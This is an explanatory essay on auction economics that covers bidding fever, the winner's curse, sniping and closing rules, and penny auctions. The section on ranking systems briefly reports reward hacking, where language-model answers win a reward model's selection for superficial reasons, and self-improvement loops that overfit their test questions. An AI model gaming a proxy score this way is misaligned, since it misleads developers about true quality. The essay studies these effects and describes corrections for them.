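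The results support the fairly narrow claim that fast contests against visible human rivals can raise bids, by a few percent in the clock auctions. A long history of bids in a slow auction seems to do little. A site's designers choose how fast a sale runs and how prominently it displays rivals, so they could create the conditions for bidding fever even if an ordinary eBay listing doesn't. A matched-pair experiment with real customers in a fast sale would be a better test than either kind of study so far.

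### When the thrill is part of the purchase

Asker (2011), commenting on Podwol and Schneider's experiment, remarked that such research helps in thinking about when behaviour might invite paternalistic intervention. If bidding fever does raise bids, the strongest reason not to intervene is that buyers may be getting enjoyment for the extra money, just as people do when they pay to play games or watch football.

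Lee and Malmendier's model includes this possibility by adding an amount π to the value of an item won at auction. Recall Dana, who values Cashflow 101 at $160 and can buy it from a retailer for $129.95. Say that winning is worth another $12 to her while she is bidding. Losing leaves her with a gain of $30.05 from the retailer, so she should bid up to the price at which winning gives her the same:

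160 + 12 − price = 30.05

This gives $141.95, which is the retailer's price plus π. She wins and pays $140.

If she still values the pleasure of winning afterwards, her gain is $32, which is $1.95 more than she would have gained by buying from the retailer. If the pleasure vanishes when the auction ends, her gain is $20, which is $10.05 less than she would have gained from the retailer. She made the same bid and paid the same price in both cases, so her purchase records can't show which case is true.

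A short-lived pleasure, such as a concert, can still count as a benefit. The troubling case is when Dana badly wants to win, pays for it, and then gets little or nothing from winning. People usually enjoy getting what they want, but a bid measures only how much they want it.

It also matters which part of the auction Dana enjoys. Ariely and Simonson include the pleasure of bidding and competing among the influences on online bidders. Dana gets that pleasure whether she wins or loses, so only the pleasure of *winning* belongs in π. The pleasure of bidding is a good reason to take part in an auction, but not much of a reason to pay $140 unless paying more keeps the contest going.

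Some of the laboratory evidence suggests that this pleasure is real. In Adam and colleagues' second experiment, students rated their joy at winning at 8.1 on an eleven-point scale and their frustration at losing at 4.7. The first experiment fits less well with the idea that excited bidders are paying for a better experience. The fast clock raised bids against human opponents but weakened the skin response to learning the result. If bidders had bid more because winning would feel better, one would expect a stronger response. The second experiment, however, found no such weakening.

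Descending auctions offer another check, because anyone who gets extra pleasure from winning should accept sooner, at a higher price. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2013) reported an experiment with more than 90 people in which a faster clock made bidders more excited but lowered the final price. This looks more like excited people taking bigger risks than people paying extra to win, though it could also be impatience, since a slow clock gives bidders a reason to accept early and get the auction over with. The students bidding for jars of coins got their excitement from a matching task before the auction began, so their higher bids are hard to describe as payment for the thrill of the auction.

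This shows that arousal can raise a bid without the auction giving the bidder anything extra, so a platform can't simply count the extra money as a measure of enjoyment. π may still be worth something to a particular buyer.

### Judging welfare when choices conflict

Dana will pay $140 when excited but not when calm. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to handle such conflicts. They describe every choice by the options available and by an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that can affect what people choose but that an observer has no reason to count when judging what is good for them. Examples include the order of a list and when someone has to decide.

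Under their basic rule, option *x* is better for a person than option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any ancillary condition. The rule is cautious because it doesn't rank the two if the person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y*. Formally, let *C*(*X*, *d*) be what the person chooses from the set *X* under condition *d*. Then *x* is better than *y* if *y* is never in *C*(*X*, *d*) when *X* contains both options, whatever the condition *d*.

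Treat Dana's excitement as the ancillary condition, and suppose that she would stop at $129.95 when calm and at $141.95 when excited. In both states she would rather win the game for $120 than buy it from the retailer, and would rather buy it from the retailer than win it for $150, so the rule ranks those options. Her choices conflict at prices between $129.95 and $141.95, so the rule doesn't rank winning at those prices against buying from the retailer. The effect on her of paying $140 then lies somewhere between a loss of $10.05 and a gain of $1.95. That range reflects the conflict in her choices, but it isn't much help to someone who has to decide whether to redesign the auction.

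To narrow the range, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices made under conditions where other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Such evidence might concern attention, memory, or the ability to forecast consequences. They would discard Dana's excited bid if she had forgotten the retailer's listing or wrongly expected to treasure her victory for weeks. Excitement alone wouldn't be reason to discard it, since an excited person may still understand the options.

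Much of the criticism concerns how heavily the rule depends on this second step. Without this step, the rule may rank very few options, because almost any choice changes under some condition. It can also count a consistent mistake as a preference. A buyer who always ignores postage will choose the listing with the lower headline price even when it costs more overall, and the basic rule will rank that listing higher. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, and Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare Economics and Bounded Rationality*, argue for starting instead with a model of how people choose and using it to infer what they prefer. That can give more precise answers, but their accuracy depends on the model. In Dana's case, the analyst would already have to know whether π is an enjoyment or an error.

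Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that economists who remove mistakes from people's choices are assuming that each real person has a rational person inside, with consistent preferences. That inner person may not exist. Perhaps Dana likes contests when she is in one and dislikes them the next morning, and neither attitude is her true preference.

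This is also a problem for considered preference, the standard used here, which favors the calm Dana's judgment over the excited Dana's. That choice is defensible because the calm Dana is better able to weigh the contest against the bill, even if she is no more real. She is still free to decide that the contest is worth $12. But if calm people consistently disagreed about whether the thrill was worth the money, the right response would be to let each of them choose.

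### Evidence that could tell them apart

Researchers could look for later regret by asking winners a week afterwards whether they would make the same purchase again at the same price. They would also need to ask why people said no, because a winner who has just discovered the retailer's listing may regret missing it without regretting the contest. The winner of the $20 bill clearly thought the bidding had gone too far, but one case is little evidence of how common such regret is.

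The results of a refund offer would be easy to misread, though offering refunds seems more rigorous than asking. Suppose the site lets Dana return the game for $140 and buy it from the retailer for $129.95. If she refuses, she may still value having won, or she may just not want the bother. If she accepts, the thrill may still have been worth something to her, since most people who enjoyed a concert would also take their money back the next day if offered it.

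Limits set in advance avoid that problem because the buyer chooses them before having the experience. Ku defines auction fever as bidding past one's own limit, so it can be measured without knowing how much anyone values the item. But a bidder can have good reasons to exceed a limit. In a common-value auction, rival bids give information about what the item is worth, and some people enter a low first figure on purpose. It would be better to ask for two numbers beforehand: the most the person would pay for the item, and how much extra they would pay to win it at auction when they could buy it elsewhere. If Dana's second number is $12, her $140 bid is not a mistake by her own calm judgement. If it is zero, the extra $10.05 needs another explanation.

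People's willingness to bid again is also useful evidence of whether the thrill benefits them, if they are asked at the right moment. Return visits alone aren't enough, because a person may come back each time with the same mistaken idea of how good winning will feel. A more informative test would show people what they paid last time and what the item cost elsewhere, wait until they were calm, and then let them choose between another auction and a fixed price.

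## The winner's curse, in bidders and in systems that rank

Bidders can also overpay when they are calm and no cheaper listing exists, if the item has a common value that they all have to estimate. The estimates may be right on average, but the winner is usually the bidder with the highest one, which is probably too high. A winner who hasn't allowed for this may pay more than the item is worth, a loss economists call the winner's curse.

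The mistake is that bidders naturally estimate an item's value using only what they know. They should also take into account that everyone else thought it was worth less, because they will only have to pay if that is true.

### How much to take off

Suppose five people bid for a box of old coins that any of them could resell for $100, though none of them knows this. Each person's estimate may be off by up to $20 in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely. From lowest to highest, the five estimates will on average be about $87, $93, $100, $107 and $113. Their mean is right, but the highest is about $13 too high.

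More generally, let *n* bidders make errors between −*a* and +*a*. Their errors divide a range of width 2*a* into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equally wide on average. The highest error is one gap below the top of the range:

*a* − 2*a*/(*n* + 1) = *a*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

With *a* = $20 and *n* = 5, this is $13.33. If everyone bids their own estimate in a first-price sealed auction, the winner loses that much on average. Under second-price rules the winner pays the second-highest estimate, about $107, and still loses.

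To break even in the first-price auction, bidders have to take $13.33 off their estimates, which economists call shading the bid. They have to take off more if they want a profit. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, give the further reduction as 2*a*/(*n* + 1) when all bidders follow their best strategy and care only about expected profit. (This is a close approximation for estimates that aren't near the limits of what the item could be worth.) For *a* = $20, the reductions are:

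| Bidders | To break even | Further reduction for profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.67 | $13.33 | $20 |
| 4 | $12.00 | $8.00 | $20 |
| 5 | $13.33 | $6.67 | $20 |
| 7 | $15.00 | $5.00 | $20 |
| 20 | $18.10 | $1.90 | $20 |

In a first-price auction with private values, having more rivals gives bidders reason to bid closer to their value, as Vickrey's formula showed. When the value is common, more rivals also inflate the winning estimate further, and in this example the two effects cancel out. Someone who bids more aggressively because there are more rivals has accounted for only the first effect.

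### From oil leases to jars of pennies

The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil industry. In 1971 three engineers at Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, argued that companies earned poor returns on offshore drilling rights because the winners tended to be the ones who had overestimated the oil. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the engineers' job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They also studied a sale in Alaska where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*. That gap doesn't show that the winners lost money, since the oil could have been worth more than the winning bids.

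Many economists were skeptical because the theory implied that large companies kept making the same expensive mistake year after year. Kagel and Levin mention a more cynical explanation, that an oil company might complain about overbidding in the hope that its rivals would bid less. Profit records don't settle the question either. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found in 1987 that buyers lost money on average in early offshore sales with seven or more bidders, as the winner's curse would predict. But most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so the companies may have corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected but guessed that number wrong. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) show in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* that fear of the curse can also keep bidders from bidding at all, which prevents some worthwhile sales.

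Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, asked 419 MBA students to make sealed bids on jars of coins and collections of paper clips, each worth exactly $8, a value the researchers knew but the students didn't. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. Yet across 48 auctions the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. A few very high bids raised that average, but the winning bid was above $8 in 26 of the 48 auctions.

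Each student knew the size of their bidding group, which ranged from 4 to 26 people. Students in larger groups did not bid significantly less. The highest of 26 bids is usually higher than the highest of 4, so the average winning bid rose by about 18 cents for each extra bidder.

### What experience corrects

Bazerman and Samuelson's students got no results until the end, so they had no chance to learn from their losses. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, people bid repeatedly, using private estimates much like those in the coin example. After each auction they saw every bid, every estimate and the true value. New bidders still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, although the best strategy would have earned them $1.90 per auction. The highest bid exceeded the break-even level in 82 percent of these auctions, and 40 percent of the bidders went bankrupt.

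People who had already taken part in at least one such experiment did better. In groups of three or four they made $4.32 per auction, a little over half of the $7.48 that the theory predicted. But in groups of six or seven the same people lost $0.54 per auction, when they could have made $4.82.

The formula suggests why, since the break-even reduction is 60 percent of *a* with four bidders and 75 percent with seven. A bidder who has learned by trial and error to take off 65 percent will make money in the smaller group and lose it in the larger one. People seem to learn from losses to bid less, but not why, so they don't adjust enough when the number of rivals changes. Some of the improvement may not be learning, because people who went bankrupt may have been less likely to come back.

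Professional experience does not protect bidders much either, at least in the laboratory. Kagel and Levin report that commercial construction bidders also suffered from the winner's curse. These bidders may do better in their own trade, where they know the jobs and the competitors.

Buyers on eBay seem to have partly allowed for the problem. In *The Winner's Curse, Reserve Prices, and Endogenous Entry*, Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) studied auctions of coins, which have a large common-value element because many buyers care about resale and can't inspect the coin before bidding. Their working paper, *Winner Curse, Reserve Prices and Endogenous Entry*, found that bidders made slim profits on average, whereas beginners in laboratory auctions lost heavily. It also found that previous bidding experience did not significantly affect how people bid. To measure the curse, Bajari and Hortacsu fitted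 a model that assumes a bidding strategy and uses it to infer bidders' estimates of a coin's value from their bids. Because the strategy is assumed, the model is better evidence of how large a correction bidders should make than of whether they reason their way to it.

### The same arithmetic in a ranking system

The winner's curse arises whenever somebody picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, even outside an auction. Suppose two ads each have a true click rate of 50 percent, and a model independently predicts either 40 or 60 percent for each, with equal probability. The predictions are right on average. But three times out of four, at least one ad has a prediction of 60 percent, so if a system always shows the ad with the higher prediction, the prediction for the ad it shows averages 55 percent.

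In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) use this example to explain a problem in online advertising, where software picks the most promising ad and then bids for the space to show it. Overestimating the ad's click rate can therefore lead the software to bid too much and overcharge the advertiser. On real advertising data, they found that without correction, the average predicted click rate of the selected ads was off by more than 3 percent.

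Smith and Winkler (2006) called the general problem the optimizer's curse. With three equally good options, and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high by 0.85 on average. The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in quality, because the one that looks best is then more likely to be the best. It averages 0.54 if the options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. These figures come from a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because a simulation error in the original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54. A feed choosing among many similar posts is probably closer to the case of equally good options.

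Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes a user will watch each of 30 videos, and puts the one with the highest prediction at the top of the page. The true watch times average 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²). If the watch times and errors both follow a bell curve, the highest prediction averages about 20 minutes, but the user will watch that video for less than 14 minutes on average.

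The remedy is to move each estimate toward the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted estimate = *m* + *b*(estimate − *m*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *m* is the average true value, *τ* is the standard deviation of the true values, and *s* is the standard deviation of the errors. For the video site, *b* is 9/25, or 0.36, so a prediction of 20 minutes becomes 13.6.

If all the predictions are equally noisy, the adjustment lowers the top video's estimate but doesn't change the order. But suppose the video with the 20-minute prediction is new, while an older one has a prediction of 17 minutes with an error of only 1, because many people have already watched it. For the older video, *b* is 0.9 and the adjusted estimate is 16.3, so the site should show it first.

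Picking the video with the highest adjusted estimate doesn't bring back the winner's curse if *m*, *τ* and *s* are right, because 13.6 is then the average true value of all videos with a prediction of 20, including those ranked first. Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a popular explanation of the problem, objected that it might, since the adjusted estimates are only more estimates. Their objection is stronger when *m*, *τ* and *s* are guesses. A site that overestimates how much its videos really differ will shrink the predictions too little, and its top picks will still tend to fall short of their adjusted estimates.

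### Better forecasts and better choices

Companies run into the optimizer's curse when they test several versions of a product and launch the one that did best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) tried shrinkage at Meta on 167 experiments that the company had repeated. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by about 12 percent, and a version that varies the amount of shrinkage between experiments reduced it by about 21 percent.

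A correction can make the forecast of the winner's performance more accurate without improving the choice of winner. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments. Uncorrected averages were generally best for choosing which version to launch, but the best way to forecast that version's performance depended on how much the versions differed. A company that only has to pick a version may not need a correction, but it probably does if it has to decide whether the improvement justifies the cost of switching.

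Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a similar pattern in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposes four rewrites, and the system keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions on a set of test questions. Every round uses the same questions, so lucky scores can accumulate. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, shrinkage reduced the gap between the winners' average measured advantage and the held-out figure from 5 points to no more than 0.6. But none of the stricter rules they tested for accepting a rewrite beat the simple rule over whole runs.

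Developers also use reward models, which predict human approval, to pick the best of several answers from a language model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction. With more answers, the top one is more likely to rank first because of an error in the reward model. They show that the true quality of the chosen answer can rise and then fall as the number of answers grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed this on a set of school math problems, where accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and dropped to 71.5 percent when the system chose among 512 answers.

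The random errors in the video example can't explain that fall. With those errors, a longer list of videos inflates the top prediction more, but the top video still gets better on average. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to unusual answers, which differ from those the reward model learned from and can earn high scores for superficial reasons. A larger search finds more of them. When the researchers lowered the scores of answers that a second model identified as unusual, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1 percent. Like shrinkage, this method discounts doubtful scores, but it requires recognizing which scores are doubtful.

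### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place

The kind of shrinkage used for the videos assumes that the errors average out to zero. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show what can happen when they don't. They simulated a program for placing refugees in cities, designed so that no way of assigning people could beat random assignment. A standard method that relied on a predictive model still reported employment gains of around 60 percent. Using one dataset to choose the assignments and another to evaluate them does not reliably fix this, because the two resulting models can be wrong in the same direction.

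A prediction can also be accurate but about the wrong thing. Suppose the video site correctly predicts that a user will watch a video for exactly 20 minutes, but the next day the user would say 5 minutes had been plenty. There is no random error, so *b* is 1 and shrinkage leaves the prediction at 20. More viewing data would only confirm the 20 minutes. A buyer who overestimates the value of a box of coins will find out when they try to resell it, but the site can't learn from minutes watched that the user would later consider 15 of them unnecessary.

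## Late bidding and the rule for ending an auction

Bidders can also run out of time before bidding as high as they would have gone. eBay auctions have traditionally had a hard close, meaning they end at a fixed time regardless of bidding activity, and many people snipe, or bid at the last moment. Sniping seems pointless because eBay's software bids for users up to their maximum, so entering the same maximum days earlier should work just as well. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) reports that eBay made this point in 1999, on a page where it also told users it would not accept complaints about sniping.

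### What a sniper gains

*Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2015) shows the bids in a real seven-day eBay auction. About six hours before the end, one bidder took the lead with a bid of $10. The next-highest bid was $8.50 and the minimum increment was 50 cents, so the price stood at $9. With three seconds left, a sniper bid $19.52 and won the item for $10.50.

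Nobody knows how high the leader would have bid. Suppose the leader was an incremental bidder, who would raise their bid only after losing the lead. The table compares the snipe with the same $19.52 bid entered an hour before the auction ended.

| Most the leader would pay | Sniper bids an hour early | Sniper bids with 3 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Sniper wins and pays $10.50 | Sniper wins and pays $10.50 |
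| $15 | Sniper wins and pays $15.50 | Sniper wins and pays $10.50 |
| $25 | Leader wins and pays about $20 | Sniper wins and pays $10.50 |

If the leader would pay up to $15, waiting saves the sniper $5. If the leader would pay up to $25, waiting lets the sniper win an item that the leader values more. But waiting gains nothing if the leader has already entered a true maximum, because the software immediately raises the leader's bid in response. Vickrey's advice to bid your full value still holds, but the timing of that bid matters against incremental bidders.

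Some snipers want to hide what they know. When an antiques dealer bids early, everyone else can infer that the piece is probably genuine. One bidder told Roth and Ockenfels that a known expert who bids early has "authenticated the item for free".

Others worry about shill bids, which a seller places through a friend or a second account to push up the price. If a buyer has entered a maximum of $60 and the best real rival bid is $40, shill bids of $45, $50 and $55 would take the price to about $56. A buyer who waits until the last seconds leaves the seller no time to do this. *Shilling, Squeezing, Sniping* credits a 2017 paper by Bose and Daripa with the idea that late bidding is a response to shilling.

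Roth and Ockenfels also suggest that sniping may be a sort of unspoken agreement among bidders against the seller. Late bids sometimes fail to arrive, so if everyone waits, some bids will get lost and the winner will pay less. Some people may also bid late because they procrastinate, or because they found the auction in a list that put those ending soonest at the top.

### Comparing eBay with Amazon

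Amazon used to run auctions under nearly the same rules as eBay's, but with a soft close, meaning that any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another bid. An attentive rival could always reply to a sniper. If people snipe to prevent replies, they should do it on eBay but not on Amazon, whereas procrastinators should bid late on both.

Roth and Ockenfels collected 240 auctions each from eBay and Amazon in late 1999 and early 2000, half for computers and half for antiques. On eBay, 89 of the 240 auctions received a bid in the last minute and 29 in the last ten seconds. On Amazon, one auction received a bid in the last minute and none in the last ten seconds, counting back from when the auction would have ended without that bid. More experienced users bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon. On eBay, 59 percent of antiques auctions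 and 40 percent of computer auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, which fits the idea that experts were hiding information.

They also sent questionnaires to 368 eBay users who had bid in the last minute of an auction, and a fifth of them replied. Of these, 91 percent said they usually planned to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. But 86 percent had at least once started a bid that didn't reach eBay before the auction closed.

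Buyers and sellers had chosen which site to use, so eBay may have attracted the kind of people who snipe. To rule this out, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, randomly assigned people to closing rules. Participants bid in pairs for an imaginary item. The researchers assigned each bidder a value for the item between $6 and $10, and paid the winner that value in cash, minus the price. Each auction had an early stage, with time to answer every bid, followed by a last round. With a hard close, the auction ended after that round. With a soft close, a bid in the last round returned the auction to the early stage.

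At first, about 40 percent of people bid in the last round whatever the rule. By the eighteenth auction, only about 10 percent bid that late with the soft close. With the hard close, 50 percent did when a late bid had a one-in-five chance of getting lost, and 80 percent did when late bids always arrived.

People sniped more when no bid could be lost, and the gap between 50 and 80 percent helps to identify their motive. The increase makes sense if they were trying to beat incremental bidders, since a late bid is more useful for that when it is sure to arrive. If they had been sniping in the hope that some bids would get lost, they should have sniped less.

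Bidders may not need to understand the closing rule to adapt to it. Duffy and Ünver (2007) simulated bidders whose strategies evolved through a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the strategies that do well. These bidders also came to bid late or early depending on the closing rule.

Evidence from eBay itself points the same way. The National Bank of Belgium's *Some evidence on late bidding in eBay auctions* (2008) found no sign that bidders gained from collusion, and described late bidding as a response to people who bid several times. It also found that experts were typically the last to bid, so hiding information seems to play a part. On one point it disagrees with Roth and Ockenfels, because its bidders tended to bid slightly *earlier* as they got to know eBay. Economists are still studying which motive matters more, and Bersak and Eddhir (2025) put the choice in their title, *Common-values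 or a rational response to irrationality?*

### A small gain for the sniper

For ordinary goods, sniping doesn't save much money. For *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, Ely and Hossain (2006) bid in 566 eBay auctions for new DVDs. They chose a limit for each film and entered it either on the auction's first day or in the last five seconds. They won about 9 percentage points more often when they sniped, but they were only about 18 cents better off per auction, with an average limit of $14.05. When they looked separately at auctions with high and low limits, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

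The researchers found two effects that nearly cancelled out. Early bids provoked rivals into raising theirs, and the average rival's final bid was about $1.58 lower when the researchers sniped. But early bids also deterred people from entering the auction, since they could bid on another copy of the same film. The researchers faced an average of 2.5 rivals when they bid early and 3.9 when they sniped. Sniping may be worth more for a rare antique, because rivals have no other copies to turn to.

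### The bidders who lose

Losing to a snipe seems to put some people off auctions altogether. Backus and colleagues, who worked at eBay, followed first-time bidders who were leading with a minute to go and then lost. Some were outbid in the last three seconds, too late to respond, while the rest were outbid slightly earlier and had a chance to respond. Since everyone in the study lost, losing alone can't explain any difference between the groups.

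About 49 percent of the comparison group did not bid in another eBay auction within a year, though some kept buying at fixed prices. Among those who lost to a snipe, the share was about 3.5 percentage points higher. Controlling for the category of goods reduced the gap to 1.4 points. In a smaller sample of common products that allowed controls for the specific product, the gap was 3.8 points.

They think these figures are too low. Sniping is most common in auctions with few bidders, which tend to be for things that are hard to find elsewhere. People looking for such things have more reason to come back to eBay anyway, which would hide some of the effect of sniping.

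Their solution uses time zones. When an auction ends at midnight in New York, it is 9 p.m. in San Francisco, and many Californians are still awake and bidding by hand. When an auction ends at midnight in San Francisco, most of the country is asleep, but sniping software still bids. Among losing leaders whose auction ended at midnight local time, nearly 15 percent on the West Coast had lost to a snipe, compared with roughly 8 percent on the East Coast.

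If those two groups are otherwise alike, any difference in how often they return must come from the sniping. Suppose the West Coast group were 1.26 points less likely to return. The 7-point difference in sniping would have caused that, so losing to a snipe would make a person 1.26 ÷ 0.07 = 18 points less likely to return. Economists call the time zone an instrument because it changes the chance of a snipe without (they hope) affecting anything else that matters. The researchers' actual model is more complicated but uses the same logic, and its most restrictive version gives about 18 points.

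Dividing by 0.07 makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors. If people who bid at midnight in California were 1 percentage point less likely to return for some unrelated reason, the estimate would be about 14 points too high. Different versions of the model gave estimates from 15 to 40 points.

The simple comparison is also sensitive to how sniping is defined. When the researchers counted everyone who lost the lead in the last six seconds as sniped, the gap disappeared. They interpret this as a sign that only people with no chance to respond are put off, which is plausible, but that is a lot to conclude from a three-second change in the cutoff. An effect of a few points seems likely, but there is much less reason to believe the 18-point estimate.

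*Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, a later study by Backus, Blake and colleagues (2017), examined another kind of sudden loss. Some eBay auctions have a "Buy It Now" price, and anyone who pays it ends the auction immediately. Of the first-time bidders who were leading when this happened, 28 percent did not bid in another auction within a year. Each extra day in the lead raised that share by 6 to 7 percentage points.

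Time in the lead made almost no difference to bidders who lost the lead with more than 12 hours to go. They had wasted their time too but had a chance to bid again, so annoyance at wasted time doesn't seem to explain the effect. The researchers conclude that the longer people lead, the more they expect to win, and the more a sudden loss disappoints them. These people came back less often to bid on another of the same item, and those who did return didn't bid higher. Attachment to the item, one of the proposed causes of bidding fever, would be expected to make them return and bid more.

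Someone who leaves auctions and buys at fixed prices instead could easily be better off. But their leaving is a loss for eBay's auction business. It also affects the data, because the people who most dislike sniping stop bidding.

### The same preferences, recorded differently

Ann bid too late for Ben to respond, so his last bid was $45, although the item was worth $80 to him. Under a soft close he could have responded, so an observer could draw different conclusions about the same preferences depending only on the closing rule.

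Ariely and colleagues found that once bidders had some experience, the price at the end of the early stage was more than 90 percent of the final price with the soft close. With the hard close, it was about 70 percent when late bids could get lost and less than 50 percent when they couldn't. Someone who checked prices shortly before the end of a hard-close auction could badly underestimate demand.

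However, soft-close bids are good evidence only of what the losers would have paid, since a leader with no challenger has no reason to bid more. For this reason, the median final bid of experienced bidders stayed lower in the soft-close auctions than in the hard-close auctions, where it rose to about 100 percent of their true value, probably in part because losing to snipes taught them to bid that much. Hard-close bids are good evidence of what careful bidders would pay, but they are too low for people who had no time to respond to a snipe, many of them probably newcomers.

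An analyst can partly correct for this by treating the last bid of someone who lost to a snipe as the minimum the item was worth to them. In Haile and Tamer's method, that means dropping the upper limit on that person's value. But this requires a record of how long each bidder had to respond, which a list of everyone's highest bids doesn't include. The list also leaves out people who arrived after the price had passed the most they would pay. *The effects of proxy bidding and minimum bid increments within eBay auctions* reports that in many cases only a minority of potential bidders appear in the bid history.

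### Time to respond, or a longer contest

In August 2026, eBay dropped the hard close for all of its auctions in Australia. A bid in the last minute now resets the clock to 60 seconds, and the auction ends only when a full minute passes without a bid. Drecksler (2026), in *eBay applies Extended Bidding to every auction in Australia on August 17*, reports eBay's claim that a pilot led to stronger bidding and, on many high-demand listings, higher final prices. The company had started testing the format on trading cards a year earlier, when it said that collectors had been asking for it, according to cllct's *eBay testing extended bidding for trading cards*. Its help pages in the US, UK, Canada and Germany still called the feature a limited test at the time of the Australian announcement, according to Morton (2026), in *Say Goodbye To Sniping?*

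eBay told Australian users that the change would give committed buyers a fair chance to place their best bid. For an incremental bidder, it probably does. But sellers may gain the most. Glover and Raviv (2012), in *Revenue non-equivalence between auctions with soft and hard closing mechanisms*, found that soft-close auctions on Yahoo ended $25 to $44 higher than hard-close ones, a difference of 13 to 20 percent. Yahoo's sellers chose the rule themselves, so some of that may come from differences between sellers. In Ely and Hossain's experiment, sellers lost only 2 to 3 percent when the researchers sniped, though a closing rule affects every bidder in the auction and not just one.

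Buyers pay that extra money, and they disagree about whether extended bidding is worth it. In comments on Steiner (2026), *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?*, a professional buyer who has 125 to 225 snipes pending at any time wrote that extended bidding would probably make buying on eBay impossible. Another reader, who kept losing to bids placed with a second or two left, liked the new rule a lot.

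A soft close helps only the people who are watching. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2019) found that people still sniped on Overstock, which had a soft close, by bidding just before the period in which a bid would extend the auction. This sniping affected revenue more than sniping on eBay did. The sniping service eSnipe has already adapted to eBay's test by bidding within each extension, as cllct reports in *eBay's extended bidding test draws mixed reviews from card buyers, sellers, snipers*. Under either rule, someone who can't watch the end of an auction is still best off entering the most they are willing to pay.

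The length of the extension also matters. Amazon's ten minutes gave people time to check what the item cost elsewhere. Sixty seconds leaves time to click but little time to think, so rivals can end up trading quick bids at the end of a sale, much like the conditions that produced bidding fever in the laboratory. A clock that restarts is even more worrying when every bid costs a fee, as in penny auctions. Snipers are better protected from these rapid exchanges. Of those who answered Roth and Ockenfels, 88 percent said they knew early in the auction what they were willing to pay, and those who leave the bid to software don't have to watch the auction.

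Higher prices under a soft close could therefore mean that people now get to bid what an item is worth to them, or that competing leads them to bid more than that. The new rule helps a leader whose limit is $15 if they use the chance to reply and stop at $15, but harms them if they keep replying until the price reaches $25. eBay's revenue goes up either way. eBay could find out how often each happens by privately asking a sample of bidders for their limits in advance, counting how many exceed them during the extensions, and asking those people why.

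## Formats that earn from persistence: penny auctions and live-stream sales

In an ordinary auction, losing bidders pay nothing, so the site earns money only when somebody buys something. In a penny auction, the site charges a fee for every bid and keeps it whoever wins. Swoopo, a German company that ran the largest of these sites, usually charged 75 cents a bid in the US. Each bid added a little time to a countdown clock and, in most auctions, raised the item's price by 15 cents. Whoever had bid last when the clock ran out could buy the item at that price.

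The final price in a penny auction gives little idea of what the site earns. Wang and Xu's *Selling a Dollar for More Than a Dollar?* describes an iPad that sold for $64.97 on BigDeal, where each bid raised the price by a cent. The winner paid $117.47 in total, including the fees for 70 bids. Bidders placed 6,497 bids altogether, and BigDeal collected $4,937.72.

A penny auction resembles the sale of the $20 bill in which the two highest bidders both had to pay, except that everyone who bids has to pay. The winner may pay less than some of the losers.

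### What a bid should buy

Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, works out how often these auctions should end if bidders understand what they are buying. A bidder pays a fee *c* and wins only if nobody else bids before the clock runs out. Suppose the item is worth *v* to everyone and the price rises by *k* with each bid. After *t* bids the price is *tk*, so winning is worth *v* − *tk*. If *h* is the chance that the auction ends at that point, the latest bid breaks even when

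*h* × (*v* − *tk*) = *c*, which means *h* = *c*/(*v* − *tk*)

Suppose the prize is worth $100, a bid costs $0.75 and the price stays at zero, as it did in 18 percent of Swoopo's auctions. Then *h*, the chance that the auction ends after each bid, is 0.75/100, or 0.75 percent. The auction lasts 133.3 bids on average, so the average total in bid fees is $100, the same as the value of the prize.

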